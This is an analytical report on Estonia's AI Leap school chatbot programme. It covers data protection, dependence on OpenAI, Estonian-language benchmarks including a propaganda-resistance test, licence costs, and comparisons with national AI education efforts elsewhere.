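Two of the 12 risks in AI Leap's overview of the ethics assessment concern data handling. One is a data breach, and the other is schools' limited means to meet their legal duties.

A breach could be serious because the conversations may contain personal confessions as well as homework. Denying teachers access to the conversations removes one way for secrets to spread, but it does not protect a student whose password is stolen or prevent a security failure at a supplier. The amount of data at risk also grows each year if students do not delete old conversations and schools keep them for the full storage period.

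The bill's memorandum describes daily data processing that could involve every student in basic and upper secondary school, but concludes that the effect on students' privacy will be small because of the limits on purpose, storage and access. That seems optimistic for a system that may collect health information from teenagers for years. The limits are useful, but each works only if schools and suppliers apply it correctly.

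Schools are responsible for most of that work. As controller, a school has to sign a proper data processing contract, set a storage period and prevent unauthorised access. State and municipal schools must also follow Estonia's information security standard. In its September circular, Andmekaitse Inspektsioon (2026) told schools to consider AI's particular features as well as the usual data protection rules. A school that uses several AI applications has to do this for each one.

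A principal can read the school's contract with the foundation, but probably can't inspect OpenAI's systems or renegotiate OpenAI's terms. Any weakness in the foundation's contract with OpenAI affects all participating schools. The foundation can do much of the work for schools by preparing documents and checking the supplier, but under the ministry's reading of the law, the schools remain responsible.

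Schools cannot expect much individual help from the Data Protection Inspectorate (Andmekaitse Inspektsioon). Its annual report for 2025 describes it as probably one of the smallest supervisory authorities in Estonia and says it cannot train and advise every institution separately, so it relies on circulars, guides and regional training. These can explain what a contract must contain, but a school still needs someone who can tell whether its own contract is good enough.

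In Scotland, local authorities are the data controllers when they use AI tools in education, according to the Scottish Government's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) in schools*. One authority can therefore check a supplier for many schools at once, whereas in Estonia each school is legally responsible for a system that the foundation chose and OpenAI runs.

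## Dependence on foreign AI companies

Estonian has about a million speakers, and no Estonian company makes a model that rivals OpenAI's or Google's. Visak therefore wants the country to adapt the best foreign models to its schools and press the suppliers to change what doesn't fit. Critics respond that the supplier still decides which model runs, how it behaves and what it costs. Serious Insights, a technology analysis site, warns that OpenAI's education programme for governments risks "conflating one vendor's roadmap with a nation's digital learning strategy".

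Four of the 12 risks in AI Leap's overview of the ethics assessment come from relying on an outside supplier. A fifth is that an Estonian alternative might be worse.

The education ministry looked for a European supplier. Saadjärv, its head of education technology, says in The Innovator's *Estonia's AI Leap* that the ministry opened talks with the French company Mistral AI, but that Mistral's product could not yet do what Estonia wanted. She said the ministry would negotiate with any European company whose model met its criteria. Kallas, the education minister, did not want to wait for one. *OpenAI 교육 AI 보고서* quotes her as calling doing nothing "the worst option".

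### Weak grounding in Estonian culture

Very little of the text used to train language models is in Estonian. A model may write fluent Estonian but have little information about a novel that Estonian 10th graders read. It may also translate a chemistry term from English when Estonian textbooks use a different word. Students who see the wrong term every week may start using it.

In an interview on the day AI Leap was announced, Gert Jervan of Tallinn University of Technology called the Estonian language a big challenge for the programme (Uibo, 2025, *Professor TI-Hüppest*). A commentary from the Polish research institute IEŚ (2026) cites research in which 63 percent of Estonian users received wrong or distorted answers from the most popular models. The figure is a share of users, so someone who got one bad answer may count the same as someone who gets them daily.

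One remedy is to give developers more Estonian text. Estonia made nearly four billion words freely available to Meta, according to Estonian World's *Estonia's AI gamble*. It is also preparing legal changes to let developers train models on public texts unless the rights holders opt out, IEŚ reports. Better training data would improve a model's Estonian in every product that uses it, including the chatbots students open at home. But a company given free text might not use it to improve its model's Estonian, so Estonia also needs a way to check.

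### The language institute's benchmark

The Institute of the Estonian Language's *Keelemudelite mõõdupuu* ("yardstick of language models") ranks models on six benchmarks, each a fixed set of questions with a scoring rule. The benchmarks cover language, knowledge, safety and alignment (how well a model's behaviour matches what people want from it). Judging by their names, they deal with idioms, terminology, advice on correct usage, Estonian trivia, resistance to propaganda and probably bibliographic knowledge.

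Uiboaed and Aedmaa's *Advancing Language Resources* says the institute writes its own tests because global benchmarks miss Estonian grammar, dialects and local knowledge, and because a buyer needs objective criteria for choosing a model. Translating an English test by machine doesn't solve the problem. Sirts's *Improving Estonian Language Capabilities in Open LLMs* points out that this can change the meaning of a question and amplify errors in the original.

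A model's overall score is the plain average of its results on the tests it has taken. Suppose a model scores 80 on five tests and 50 on the sixth. Its overall score is

(5 × 80 + 50) / 6 = 75.

If the institute had never run the sixth test on that model, its score would be 80, and it would rank higher without being any better. The institute publishes the number of tests behind each average, so readers can leave out averages with missing tests.

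The institute's ranking is one of several. *Estonian Native Large Language Model Benchmark* (Lillepalu and Alumäe, 2025) compared 32 models on seven sets of questions, all from Estonian sources. The language technology group at the University of Tartu runs a third leaderboard. If a model does well on all three, its maker is less likely to have tuned it to one test.

TI-Hüpe plans to extend the institute's benchmark to school subjects but has not named the subjects or given a date. Such a test could check whether a model uses the terms and methods of the Estonian curriculum. In mathematics, for example, a correct solution could lose marks for relying on a method students haven't learned, such as L'Hôpital's rule. The foundation could then compare suppliers subject by subject before renewing a contract. Because the benchmark would test only the models' answers, the foundation would also need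 its 19 behavioural criteria to judge how an app built on a model teaches.

### Values set by the model's maker

The risk described as "value drift" in the ethics assessment arises in training, when a developer teaches a model to prefer some answers over others. Those preferences reflect judgements about politics, history and manners, which may conflict with Estonia's values. The developer can change these preferences in the next version without telling the schools.

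If a student asks whether Estonia joined the Soviet Union voluntarily in 1940, a poor model might present the fact that Estonia was occupied as one of two reasonable views. A tutor that asks questions could do the same less visibly, by asking the student to list the benefits of joining.

The institute's propaganda test covers this kind of case. It measures whether models avoid taking positions on topics that Russia uses in its strategic narratives, according to Ars Technica's *These LLMs are the best at resisting Russian propaganda* (2026). According to The Decoder's *How easily can Russian propaganda fool AI models?*, the institute put 75 questions to 60 models in English, Estonian and Russian. The questions covered 14 narratives, in neutral, biased and manipulative wording. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 graded each answer from 1 to 5, with 1 for repeating Russian talking points.

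The table gives the results from around June 2026, as reported by The Decoder and AI Directory, on a scale up to 100.

| Developer | Result |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | The two highest scores: 95.2 for Claude Fable 5 and 94.9 for Claude Opus 4.7 |
| Nvidia and Alibaba | Nemotron 3 and Qwen 3.6 Plus came next after the Claude models |
| OpenAI | 88.9 for GPT-5.4, its best model on the list |
| Google | Gemini models scored lower |
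| Mistral | Bottom third, including the new Medium 3.5 |

AI Leap's suppliers, OpenAI and Google, did worse than Anthropic. Mistral, which the ministry had hoped might offer a European alternative, did worse still. Choosing a European supplier would therefore not have guaranteed answers closer to Estonia's view of its own history.

The grading model came from the same company as the winning models, and a model may give higher scores to answers written in a style like its own. Disinformation experts from the organisation Propastop validated the grading, which makes a large bias less likely. In a separate Estonian benchmark, Sirts reports a correlation above 0.9 between human judges' scores and those of another Claude model.

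The institute tested the plain models without AI Leap's system instructions, which is a bigger limitation for schools. The foundation could ask the learning app the same 75 questions and repeat the test whenever OpenAI changes the model. Even a perfect result would cover only one kind of value. Alibaba's model may resist Russian narratives but still repeat Chinese ones, and a propaganda test would not detect a chatbot giving an Estonian teenager an American emergency number.

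### What the licences cost

The price Estonia pays OpenAI per student is not public. The closest comparison is with public universities in the United States. *OpenAI Sells Over 700,000 ChatGPT Licenses to 35 U.S. Universities* (Zujic, 2026) cites Bloomberg's finding, based on purchase orders, that they pay a few dollars per user. Those licences are for adults and include no Estonian adaptation, so Estonia's price could be quite different.

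For illustration, suppose the foundation pays €3 per student per month. For the 58,000 students it expected in 2026/27, the annual bill would be

58,000 × €3 × 12 ≈ €2.1 million,

which is more than half of the whole programme's reported budget for the pilot year. Doubling the price would add another €2.1 million.

A supplier can more easily raise its price once schools have built lessons around its product. The University of Tartu's own agreement with OpenAI lasts one year and ends on 5 December 2026, according to the university's *ChatGPT Education* page. The length of AI Leap's contract is not public. A one-year contract lets the buyer leave soon, but it also lets the supplier ask for more money every year.

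California obtained different terms, under which state agencies pay no fee per user and half price for what they use, according to *OpenAI follows Anthropic with a discounted ChatGPT deal for California* (Constantin, 2026). The state had made a similar deal for Claude months earlier, so OpenAI was competing with an existing supplier.

Paying by use would have suited Estonia in the app's first months. Only 29 percent of the invited students used it in May 2026, so if the foundation bought a licence for everyone invited, it paid for 3.4 licences per user. The advantage would shrink if more students used the app, especially since a tutor that asks questions needs several exchanges where ordinary ChatGPT needs one.

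In a November 2026 report, OpenAI advises governments to count the full cost when they buy AI for schools. For Estonia, that should include training teachers, adapting the app and possibly switching suppliers later.

### What OpenAI gets in return

Estonia is a minor source of revenue for OpenAI. By January 2026 the company had sold well over a million college licences worldwide, according to Zujic, so 20,000 Estonian students would add less than 2 percent to that number.

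Estonia is useful to AI companies mainly as an example to show other governments. The Innovator describes AI Leap as the first government deployment of ChatGPT Edu. At an education forum in London in May 2026, OpenAI (2026) presented early lessons from its partner countries, starting with Estonia, announced that Singapore had joined, and invited other countries to apply. OpenAI (2026) also mentions its education work in Estonia in its economic proposals for the European Union. In February 2025, an Anthropic executive likewise told Euronews (2025) that Estonia was "creating a model that other countries will likely follow".

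OpenAI needs a success story, so it has a reason to describe the programme generously. It wrote in May that ChatGPT Edu "now reaches over 20,000 students" in Estonia, but only about 12,400 students had opened an account by then.

The study of the app also gives OpenAI research it would struggle to do alone. The company lists "future technology design" among the uses of such national studies. If the researchers found out when a tutor should stop asking questions and start explaining, OpenAI could improve study mode for all its users without training a model on Estonian chats. Estonian students would also benefit.

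OpenAI can also introduce its other products. It mentored about 30 teams at a hackathon in Estonia where participants built classroom tools with Codex, its programming agent. Laura Kalda of AI Leap said in OpenAI's announcement that agents such as Codex could support more personal learning. Students and teachers who learn to work with one company's tools may well keep buying them later.

Fintechnews Baltic's *Estonia Brings AI into Classrooms* (2026) says that countries in OpenAI's wider programme for governments must invest in Stargate, the company's American data centre project. There is no public evidence that Estonia has invested in Stargate or that AI Leap depends on such an investment.

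Estonia has more bargaining power than its size would suggest because it serves as an example. According to Apolitical, its two non-negotiable conditions were a ban on training models on students' chats and referrals to local help. The Innovator reports that OpenAI and Google also had to agree to store the programme's data in specified data centres. These terms are the best evidence for Visak's approach, since a school buying licences alone could hardly have obtained them. But Estonia's influence may fade as more countries join. OpenAI already reports that more than a million students in Jordan have used an AI assistant under its programme there.

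### Service failure

The app could stop working for an hour because of a technical fault, or permanently if OpenAI withdrew it or a government restricted its export. A short outage would do little harm now, because most invited students don't use the app in a given month. An outage would matter more if schools came to rely on the app.

Interruptions can also last longer. When The Decoder reported the results of the propaganda test, the top-scoring model, Claude Fable 5, was disabled outside the United States. A country that had chosen it for its school chatbot would have needed a replacement immediately.

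Teachers can plan a paper version of a lesson in case the service is unavailable. Keeping the whole service running without OpenAI requires another model that the foundation has already tested. Google could provide one if OpenAI's servers failed, but both companies are American, so a US export restriction could affect both at once.

### An Estonian app

Building the app in Estonia would reduce the supplier's control, but the ethics assessment warns that the app could be worse and less secure than a foreign cloud service. A small Estonian team would have to fix security holes, watch for attacks and keep up with models that improve every few months. A mistake could be serious because the app holds teenagers' private conversations. The assessment's expert group included Dan Bogdanov, who knows the country's technical abilities well as research director at the Estonian technology company Cybernetica.

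A "home-built" model could start from one that its developer has published for anyone to download and run. Training a model from nothing would be far beyond AI Leap's budget, but Estonia could train a published one further on Estonian text and run it on its own servers. The developer couldn't then raise the price of the downloaded copy or switch it off. Nvidia publishes its Nemotron models this way, and Nemotron 3 did well on the propaganda test. Estonia would still have to pay for the computers and the staff, and the model would carry values from its original training.

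Quality is the harder problem. Some students already say that ordinary ChatGPT is better than the learning app, and a weaker model would give them another reason to stop using the app. For now, it makes more sense to keep a downloadable model as a tested backup than to run the main app on it. If Estonia doesn't prepare the backup until it needs it, it will have to assemble the servers and the security team in a hurry.

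### What switching supplier would take

Visak's October 2025 slides listed possible technology partners as under watch, in negotiation, on trial or already signed. Teachers got both ChatGPT and Gemini, so they have an alternative to OpenAI. Students were meant to have the same choice, but the published figures on their use cover only ChatGPT. This leaves Estonia in a weaker bargaining position with OpenAI over students than over teachers.

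Much of the programme would still work with a different supplier. The 19 criteria, the subject materials and the learning circles do not depend on OpenAI, and the foundation could give its system instructions to another model. It would have to test the instructions again, because two models can respond differently to the same ones. The first test, in ten schools, took two months.

The foundation would also need a new contract on data storage and safety, and schools would have to agree to let the new company handle students' data. Students would need new accounts and might lose their old conversations. If the move happened mid-year, teachers would have to learn the new app while still using the old one.

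The impact study may tie Estonia to OpenAI more closely than the factors above, because its tests and chat analysis run on OpenAI's software. If the foundation changed supplier before the full results appear in 2027/28, the researchers would have to rebuild part of their method and compare students who had used two different apps.

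## Whether it was the first national rollout, and whether others can copy it

In February 2025, OpenAI called the Estonian project the world's first to integrate ChatGPT Edu into a national education system. Later in the same announcement, it described Estonia only as "one of the first countries" to integrate AI into its education system. The claim about ChatGPT Edu is true. Estonia may also have been the first country to give whole year groups access to a chatbot, though Jordan may have done so earlier. Estonia was not the first to bring AI into teaching nationwide, because South Korea had already done so in March 2025.

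### First with ChatGPT Edu

Greece and Kazakhstan signed up for ChatGPT Edu after Estonia did. Greece signed a memorandum with OpenAI in September 2025 (Fotopoulou, *Who gets to build the AI-powered classroom?*), and Kazakhstan signed its agreement on 6 November (Cyprus Mail, *OpenAI and Freedom Holding back digital education in Kazakhstan*, 2025).

This "first" concerns one company's product, and Estonia was not an especially large customer. California State University, which OpenAI's announcement lists as an existing user, has more than 20 times as many students as AI Leap had in its first year. OpenAI also wrote, in the present tense, that Estonia's deployment was the first by a government to ensure access for students across an entire nation, but no Estonian school student had access on the day of the announcement, and most had to wait another 11 months.

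### Whole year groups

The table compares what governments and companies promised with what is known to have reached schools.

| Country | Promise | Known delivery |
|---|---|---|
| Estonia | ChatGPT Edu for grades 10 and 11 by September 2025 | Access for about 20,000 students from late January 2026 |
| South Korea | AI textbooks in three subjects from March 2025 | Adoption of 30-odd percent in the first half of 2025 |
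| Kazakhstan | ChatGPT Edu for 165,000 educators | 44,000 active educators in the first month |
| Greece | ChatGPT Edu for students in 20 schools from March 2026 | Unclear |
| United Arab Emirates | Microsoft's AI tools for over 200,000 students and educators | Unclear |
| Iceland | Anthropic's Claude for several hundred teachers | Unclear |
| El Salvador | AI tutoring for over a million students | Programme in more than 1,000 schools by September 2026 |

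Kazakhstan's programme is much larger than Estonia's, but its licences are for staff. The Kazakh government's *Kazakhstan and OpenAI sign Memorandum of understanding to advance ai-powered education* promises at least 165,000 licences a year for three years. According to Astana Hub, a technology centre, 100,000 are for teachers in preschools, schools and vocational colleges, 62,800 for university staff, and 2,200 for the centre's own members. In May 2026, OpenAI reported that more than 84,000 educators had completed training and that 44,000 had sent 1.5 million prompts in the first month, or about 34 each. Those 44,000 equal 27 percent of the promised licences, though some licences may not have reached anyone by then.

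Greece planned to give students access later than Estonia did. Greek Reporter's *Greece Launches “AI in Schools” Program to Bring ChatGPT Edu Into Classrooms* (2025) gives a timetable in which teachers would train in autumn 2025, students would join under supervision from March to June 2026, and full classroom use would follow in 2026/27. According to Parapolitika, 14 of the first 20 schools were model and experimental schools, although OpenAI said the first teachers would come from schools that reflected the country's regional and social diversity. Greek model schools select students by exam, so a good result in this group might not hold in an ordinary Greek school.

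The Emirates' figure comes from a promise Microsoft made in November 2025, which Singer (2026) reported in the New York Times. The figure combines students with educators and doesn't specify grades, so it can't show that a whole year group had access. Iceland's pilot with Anthropic, announced the same month, was for teachers.

Jordan is the most serious challenge to Estonia's claim to be first. OpenAI reported in May 2026 that more than a million students there had used Siraj, an AI education assistant, but gave no starting date. If Jordan opened Siraj to all students in a grade before late January 2026, it was ahead of Estonia.

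### South Korea's AI textbooks

South Korea's AI textbooks, which adapt exercises to each student, entered schools about five months before Estonian teachers got their accounts. They covered English, mathematics and computing for several grades, including the first years of middle and high school, according to The Asia Business Daily's *'AI Digital Textbook Prevention Act' Proposed*. The programme was national in scope, but most schools did not adopt it.

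The South Korean government set aside $760 million over three years and aimed to train all teachers by 2025, according to World Education Blog's *AI textbooks to arrive in Korea* (2025). After objections, it held back the textbooks for Korean and home economics and postponed those for science and social studies until 2027. Parliament voted before the launch to make AI textbooks optional supplements, but they still entered schools as official textbooks.

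On 4 August 2025, after a single semester, parliament removed that status, so schools could use the AI textbooks only as supplementary material (The Asia Business Daily, *AI Textbooks Downgraded to Educational Materials as National Assembly Passes Bill*, 2025). Asia News Network's *South Korea pulls plug on AI textbooks* (2025) describes the change as removing the legal and financial foundations for their use. According to Financial News (2025), publishers had invested about 800 billion won and did not know whether they would recover it.

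South Korea therefore brought AI into teaching nationwide before Estonia, though it may not have been the first either. Mathematics programs that estimate what a student has mastered are much older than ChatGPT, and whether they count as AI depends on the definition.

The Korean case also shows that training and money do not guarantee that a programme will last. The textbooks were a flagship project of President Yoon Suk Yeol's government and lost their status after he left office. Private donors may give AI Leap some protection, but it also depends on state money. Estonia's next parliamentary election is due in March 2027, during the programme's second school year.

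### El Salvador and the comparison with Germany

In December 2025, El Salvador's president, Nayib Bukele, announced a partnership with Elon Musk's xAI to bring AI into more than 5,000 public schools, according to Associated Press' *El Salvador teams up with Elon Musk's xAI* (2025). The company said its chatbot, Grok, would tutor over a million students individually. By October 2026, the aim was to reach about 500,000 students, according to Estrategia & Negocios' *El Salvador lleva la IA a 1.000 escuelas para transformar el aprendizaje* (2026). Grok is only one of the tools involved, and El Salvador in English's *How El Salvador Is Using AI Tutors to Transform Public Education* (2026) also names Kira Learning and I Hate Flying Bugs as developers.

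The school reform behind the project began in ten schools in 2024 and grew to a pilot in 171. In March 2026 the World Bank (2026) approved a programme to support the reform in grades 2 to 11. By September 2026 it covered more than 1,000 schools, and Bukele promised to reach every public school within 18 months, by about March 2028. El Salvador started earlier than Estonia, but it was still extending access school by school when Estonia opened its app to two whole grades.

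Unlike Estonia, El Salvador has test results. In June 2026, students in its pilot schools took PISA for Schools, a version of the international test for individual schools. Minero's *Nayib Bukele asegura que escuelas con tutores de IA alcanzaron el nivel* (2026) reports that Bukele said their scores were comparable to the 2022 averages for Germany and Sweden. El Salvador's national mathematics score was 385 in 2025, according to El Salvador in English's *El Salvador’s Ministry of Education Presents PISA 2025 Results* (2026), while Germany's was 475 in 2022.

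AI tutors are very unlikely to explain most of that gap. Ninety points is about 0.9 standard deviations, roughly three times the average effect of structured human tutoring. The pilot schools were also different from the start. *Bukele sale al paso de críticas y defiende la reforma educativa* (Carranza, 2026) reports that Bukele later said the schools had adequate buildings, internet connections and communities willing to take part. He said they did not represent the country and that the AI tutors were not the only cause of the results, since the pilot also included teacher training and better infrastructure. Only 1,198 students took the test, about seven per school.

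The results are even weaker evidence about Grok. The pilot had been running for just over a year by September 2026, so it began months before the agreement with xAI. To judge the reform, researchers would need the same schools' earlier scores and scores from similar schools outside the pilot.

### What Education for Countries has done

OpenAI's Education for Countries program began in January 2026 with eight members: seven countries, including Estonia, and the conference of Italian university rectors. OpenAI offers members AI tools they can adapt, joint research on learning, training with certificates, and a network for sharing experience. Members choose among these, so a country can join without giving its school students ChatGPT.

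OpenAI wrote at the launch that access for high school students begins with small pilots. Estonia expanded directly from a trial with about 900 students to two whole grades, but larger countries would probably need several steps in between.

The results OpenAI published in May 2026 varied widely in kind:

- In Slovakia, early surveys at universities found that more than nine in ten educators felt more productive, saving around five hours a week.
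- In Greece, a support programme for start-ups chose 21 companies from 240 applications, which has little to do with classrooms.
- In Jordan, more than 100,000 teachers had used Siraj, in addition to the students.

The update contained no results for the Emirates, Trinidad and Tobago or the Italian universities. Singapore, which joined that month, was getting workshops for teachers and support for tools its education ministry had built, for example to practise mother-tongue languages.

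None of these figures measures learning. Slovak university staff estimated that they saved nearly three times the 1.8 hours that Estonian teachers reported, but the two groups do different work, and both were estimating their own savings. The update is therefore very weak evidence that the Estonian approach works elsewhere. In May, Estonia was also the only member for which OpenAI reported school students using ChatGPT Edu.

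### Why Estonia could move quickly

Emanuele Bardone of the University of Tartu and Ingrid Forsler of Södertörn University in Sweden interviewed 12 people involved in AI Leap, including officials, researchers and school leaders (Bardone and Forsler, 2026, in *Education Futures in the Making*). In their preliminary findings, they attribute Estonia's speed to its size and recent history. Estonia had to build its state registers from nothing after regaining independence, so it has recent experience of creating public systems. It is also small, and reforms meet relatively little bureaucratic resistance.

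The drawback is that decisions often depend more on personal contacts than on formal procedures. According to the interviews, AI Leap began suddenly and had to be ready by September, so its organisers drew experts from existing networks. One interviewee compared public policy to a mushroom that seems to appear overnight but grows from a large underground network. Another said there had been no time for gatherings "where everybody could have a chance to say something", which supports the criticism that the organisers consulted students and the public too late.

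These contacts also shaped the programme. Entrepreneurs helped to start AI Leap, but most members of the working groups were researchers in fields such as educational psychology and cognitive science. Some saw it as their role to temper Estonia's long-standing optimism about technology, which helps to explain why the app holds back answers. A government that copied the method but called different people might get a very different app.

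In the Education Technology Society podcast *Is Estonia leading the world with school AI?* (October 2026), Bardone discussed why other countries might find AI Leap hard to copy. The study's interviews are good evidence of how Estonia's expert group came together, because the interviewees were involved, but weaker evidence that other countries could not do the same, because the study examined no other countries. Kazakhstan has about 15 times Estonia's population and still trained 84,000 educators within about half a year of its agreement. Even with its personal networks, Estonia took months to pass a law on students' data.

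### Who wants to copy it

AI Leap's leaders hope it will become a model. When OpenAI published its May update, Laura Kalda of AI Leap said she was excited to help develop approaches "that other education systems can build on". Markeviciute thinks many countries could replicate the programme if they train teachers continuously, use AI across subjects and manage the work well. She warns education ministries against buying licences for a single AI tool and becoming dependent on it. So far, Estonia has followed this advice for teachers but not for students.

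The Irish parliamentary committee's hearing shows that politicians elsewhere are interested, though it does not commit Ireland to anything. Kalda told the committee that Estonia's small size perhaps made the rollout easier, the Irish Examiner reported. Her colleague Armas Riives, who heads communications, described a larger problem, saying that AI Leap encourages students to use AI wisely but "nobody knows what is the 'wise' use of AI". Ireland could therefore copy how Estonia organises the programme, but Estonia does not yet have a proven way of teaching with AI for others to adopt.

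### Which conditions matter

Estonia's small size is the best supported of the usual explanations. Both Kalda and the interviews point to it, and the staffing figures make it plausible. AI Leap's nine regional managers look after 154 schools, or about 17 each. Ireland has more than 700 second-level schools, so it would need over 40 managers at the same ratio. That would cost more and make informal coordination harder, but a national programme would still be possible.

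School autonomy helped Estonia in one respect, because its flexible curriculum let the foundation test and revise the app quickly. But autonomy also lets schools turn a programme down. Nearly all Estonian upper secondary schools joined voluntarily, whereas most South Korean schools did not adopt the AI textbooks. Schools' opinions of each programme probably mattered more than their freedom to decline it.

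There is little direct evidence that trust in digital services, a common explanation for Estonia's success, mattered here. OpenAI counted one active ChatGPT account for every four Estonians in early 2025, but that is evidence of familiarity with the product rather than trust in the state to bring it into schools. The memory of Tiger Leap probably made AI Leap easier to launch, and one of Bardone and Forsler's interviewees said the organisers had copied many aspects of the earlier programme. But this time, as Plantera points out, students are ahead of their schools, so success with computers in the 1990s is weak evidence that a chatbot will work.

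El Salvador started a programme without strong student results, so other countries can too. But students in countries with strong results may be more likely to benefit, because using a guided chatbot takes skills that stronger students are more likely to have. Nobody has tested this by giving the same app to students in countries with high and low results.

The need for a legal basis and for preparation in schools is better documented. Other European Union countries would face the same data protection rules as Estonia, though their school laws may already cover a chatbot. Training also takes time to reach everyone. Four months after Estonian teachers got access, 59 percent had activated their premium accounts, and 71 percent had by March 2026, according to Apolitical. Visak told GovInsider that the effects of training imposed from above fade once teachers return to the classroom. A country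 that copied only the courses might therefore get less from them than Estonia did.

Estonia could make its app easier to copy by publishing information it now keeps secret. Another ministry could build a chatbot that asks questions, but it could not reproduce the Estonian one without the app's full instructions and criteria, or find out what terms to demand without seeing the contract with OpenAI. If the foundation published the instructions and criteria, other countries could test the same tutor with a different model and in a different language.
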